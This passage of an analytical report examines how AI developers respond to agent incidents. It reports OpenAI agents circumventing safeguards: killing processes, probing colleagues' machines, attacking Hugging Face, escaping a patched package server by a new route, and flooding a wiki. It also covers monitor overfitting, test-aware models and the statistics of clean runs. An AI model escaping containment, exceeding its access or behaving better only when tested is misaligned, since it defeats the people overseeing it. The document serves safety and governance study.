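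This procedure is sensible, but the published evidence that it works is weak. OpenAI gave no counts, so "considerably more" could mean a rise from 20% to 50% or from 50% to 95%. OpenAI also used past failures both to design the safeguards and to test them.

The severity ratings are also questionable. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model tried to enter other employees' machines without a good reason. A reviewer who scored both as close calls would probably have rated them more severe.

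Mowshowitz, on the weblog thezvi, praised the pause and the candor but raised a more basic objection, that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts and do little to remove its motive for making them. He warned against using experience to "patch the marginal issue over and over", because more capable models will find gaps that nobody has patched. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better, but he doubted that forgetting was the real problem. The disagreement suggests that developers should publish how often the model attempts a forbidden action as well as how often the safeguards stop it, because only a drop in attempts would show that the model itself had improved.

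OpenAI's statement about the quiet weeks covered only the limited internal use it described. During those weeks, other agents were attacking Hugging Face while running in tests that OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover. When reviewers approve a safeguard, they should list every place where the same models run without it.

### When the fix covers only the route that was seen

The first repair of Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package server, shows how quickly a narrow fix can fail. On July 5 and 6, staff removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests that agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6 failed. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and early on July 8 agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server by a new method. Later that day they set up a new message board.

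A follow-up that only retried the old method would have shown complete success. The staff did not yet understand that the agents were looking for any way out, so their causal statement was too narrow and their remedy only repaired a security hole.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. One of its ten voluntary practices is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. To follow this practice properly, a developer would test whether agents can achieve the same result by any route. Anthropic similarly advises its partners to have the model under test try to escape its sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, before the real runs begin.

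Software that writes its own rules after an incident could repeat the same mistake faster. *AIR*, a paper presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, describes a system that detects an agent incident, guides the agent through containing the damage, and then writes a rule to block similar incidents. The system's success rates for detection, repair and prevention all exceeded 90% on three types of agent. Such rules would be useful against errors that recur in much the same form, but less so against an agent that looks for alternatives, because a rule based on one incident may not cover the next method.

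Monitors can also be tuned too closely to past incidents. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But during its investigation, the company improved its monitoring specifically for the behavior in that incident. If the current monitor benefited from this work, the result is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of incident.

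Developers can guard against this by dividing their past incidents into two groups before designing a remedy. Engineers work with the first group, and someone else keeps the second for the final test. That test should also include versions of the incidents with a different tool, obstacle and tempting shortcut, as well as cases from other companies. METR's collection is a starting point for finding those cases. Once a model has trained on a case, that case can no longer serve as an independent test.

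### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an agent deletes customer files in one of every 1,000 runs. Its developer retrains it and claims that deletions are now at least ten times rarer. If the runs are independent and the true rate is p, the chance of no deletions in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Runs without a deletion | Rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of this result if nothing had changed |
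|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 61% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Practically zero |

The second column uses the rule that a developer needs about 3/p runs without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate is below p. Five hundred clean runs are therefore almost no evidence of improvement here, while 3,000 are evidence of some. Supporting the claimed tenfold fall takes 30,000.

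In practice it would take even more runs. If the true rate had fallen to exactly one in 10,000, the developer should expect three deletions in 30,000 runs and would have only a 5% chance of seeing none. One deletion raises the number of runs needed to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. The developer has a good chance of seeing no deletions in 30,000 runs only if the true rate is much lower than claimed. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

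The old rate is uncertain too. Suppose the developer estimated it from three deletions in 3,000 runs and then saw none in 3,000 runs of the new version. If nothing had changed, each deletion would have been equally likely to fall in either set, so all three would fall in the first set one time in eight (0.5³). The new version would need roughly 5,150 runs without a deletion to bring that chance down to 5%.

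Replaying the dangerous moment takes far fewer runs than repeating the whole task. In the invoice case, the agent deleted files in 60% of replays from the point where the server had announced the permission. If the server sends such a reply in one run out of 600, the agent will delete files in about one run out of 1,000. A hundred replays without a deletion would put the retrained agent's deletion rate at that point below 3%, and its overall rate below one in 20,000 runs.

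This shortcut assumes that agents delete files only after such a reply, so the developer still needs ordinary runs to look for other causes. The replays should also come from many different tasks, because replaying one transcript a hundred times gives little evidence of how the agent will act for the next customer. A model that recognizes the replay as a test may also behave better than it would in real use, and running more replays won't correct for that.

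The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's weeks without a serious case. If the long-running model had seriously circumvented its safeguards in one of every 200 sessions before the pause, OpenAI would need about 600 sessions without a serious case to be confident that the rate had fallen at all. OpenAI published the approximate length of the period but not the number of sessions.

### Lessons that stay inside one organization

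A remedy that works in one hospital may never reach the next. Peerally, Carr and colleagues criticized hospitals for analyzing each incident in isolation and giving staff little feedback. Behrhorst recalls that her colleagues used to put finished reviews in a binder in the director's office and take the binder down when something similar happened. Staff saw a group meet behind closed doors and often never learned the result.

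Some hospitals speed up feedback with a "swarm", a short meeting of everyone concerned soon after an event. Behrhorst and colleagues cite a study in which incident reports rose by 52% after a hospital introduced swarms. More reports are probably a good sign here, because staff have little reason to report events if they never hear back.

A single hospital cannot fix some problems alone. The British government's *An Organisation with a Memory* (2000) counted at least 13 patients since 1985 who had died or become paralyzed because someone wrongly injected a drug into the spine. Each hospital could warn its own staff, but only national bodies and manufacturers could introduce spinal connectors that do not fit ordinary syringes. England set up a national reporting system in 2003 and has since replaced it with a newer one. National staff look for patterns in the reports and can issue alerts that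 hospitals must act on.

Collecting reports is easier than using them. Macrae argues in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that health care has put too much effort into gathering large numbers of reports and too little into investigating them and acting on the results. Judging an AI reporting system by the number of reports it receives would repeat this error.

AI developers have so far shared lessons mainly by choice, and some of this sharing has worked. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts and strengthen its sandboxes. Anthropic also used the published details to build a simulation of the Hugging Face attack for testing its models. OpenAI reported the flaw in Artifactory to the software's maker, which could then protect other customers.

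Voluntary sharing also leaves gaps. In early September, OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had filled a German wiki with their own material. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but this incident did not clearly fit either category. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards.

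OpenAI kept its promise on September 16 by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out which cases the company will report, how it will decide on disclosure and what each report will contain. It also released six reports of unexpected or worrying behavior from the previous six months. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document their safety case in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover the investigation of misalignment incidents. Both documents could help other developers, but the reporting framework is voluntary, and OpenAI still decides which of its own cases qualify.

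*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a Claude model in testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. After Anthropic disclosed this in October, a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a senior defense official in charge of designing a process for reporting them to federal officials.

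A channel for reporting incidents to the government would not by itself spread the lessons. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, finds that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules do not require an outside investigation.

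Shared reports would be most useful if they included the remedies a company tried, including those that failed, and the results it measured. For example, other developers could learn a lot from OpenAI's first repair of Artifactory, which agents got around within about two days.
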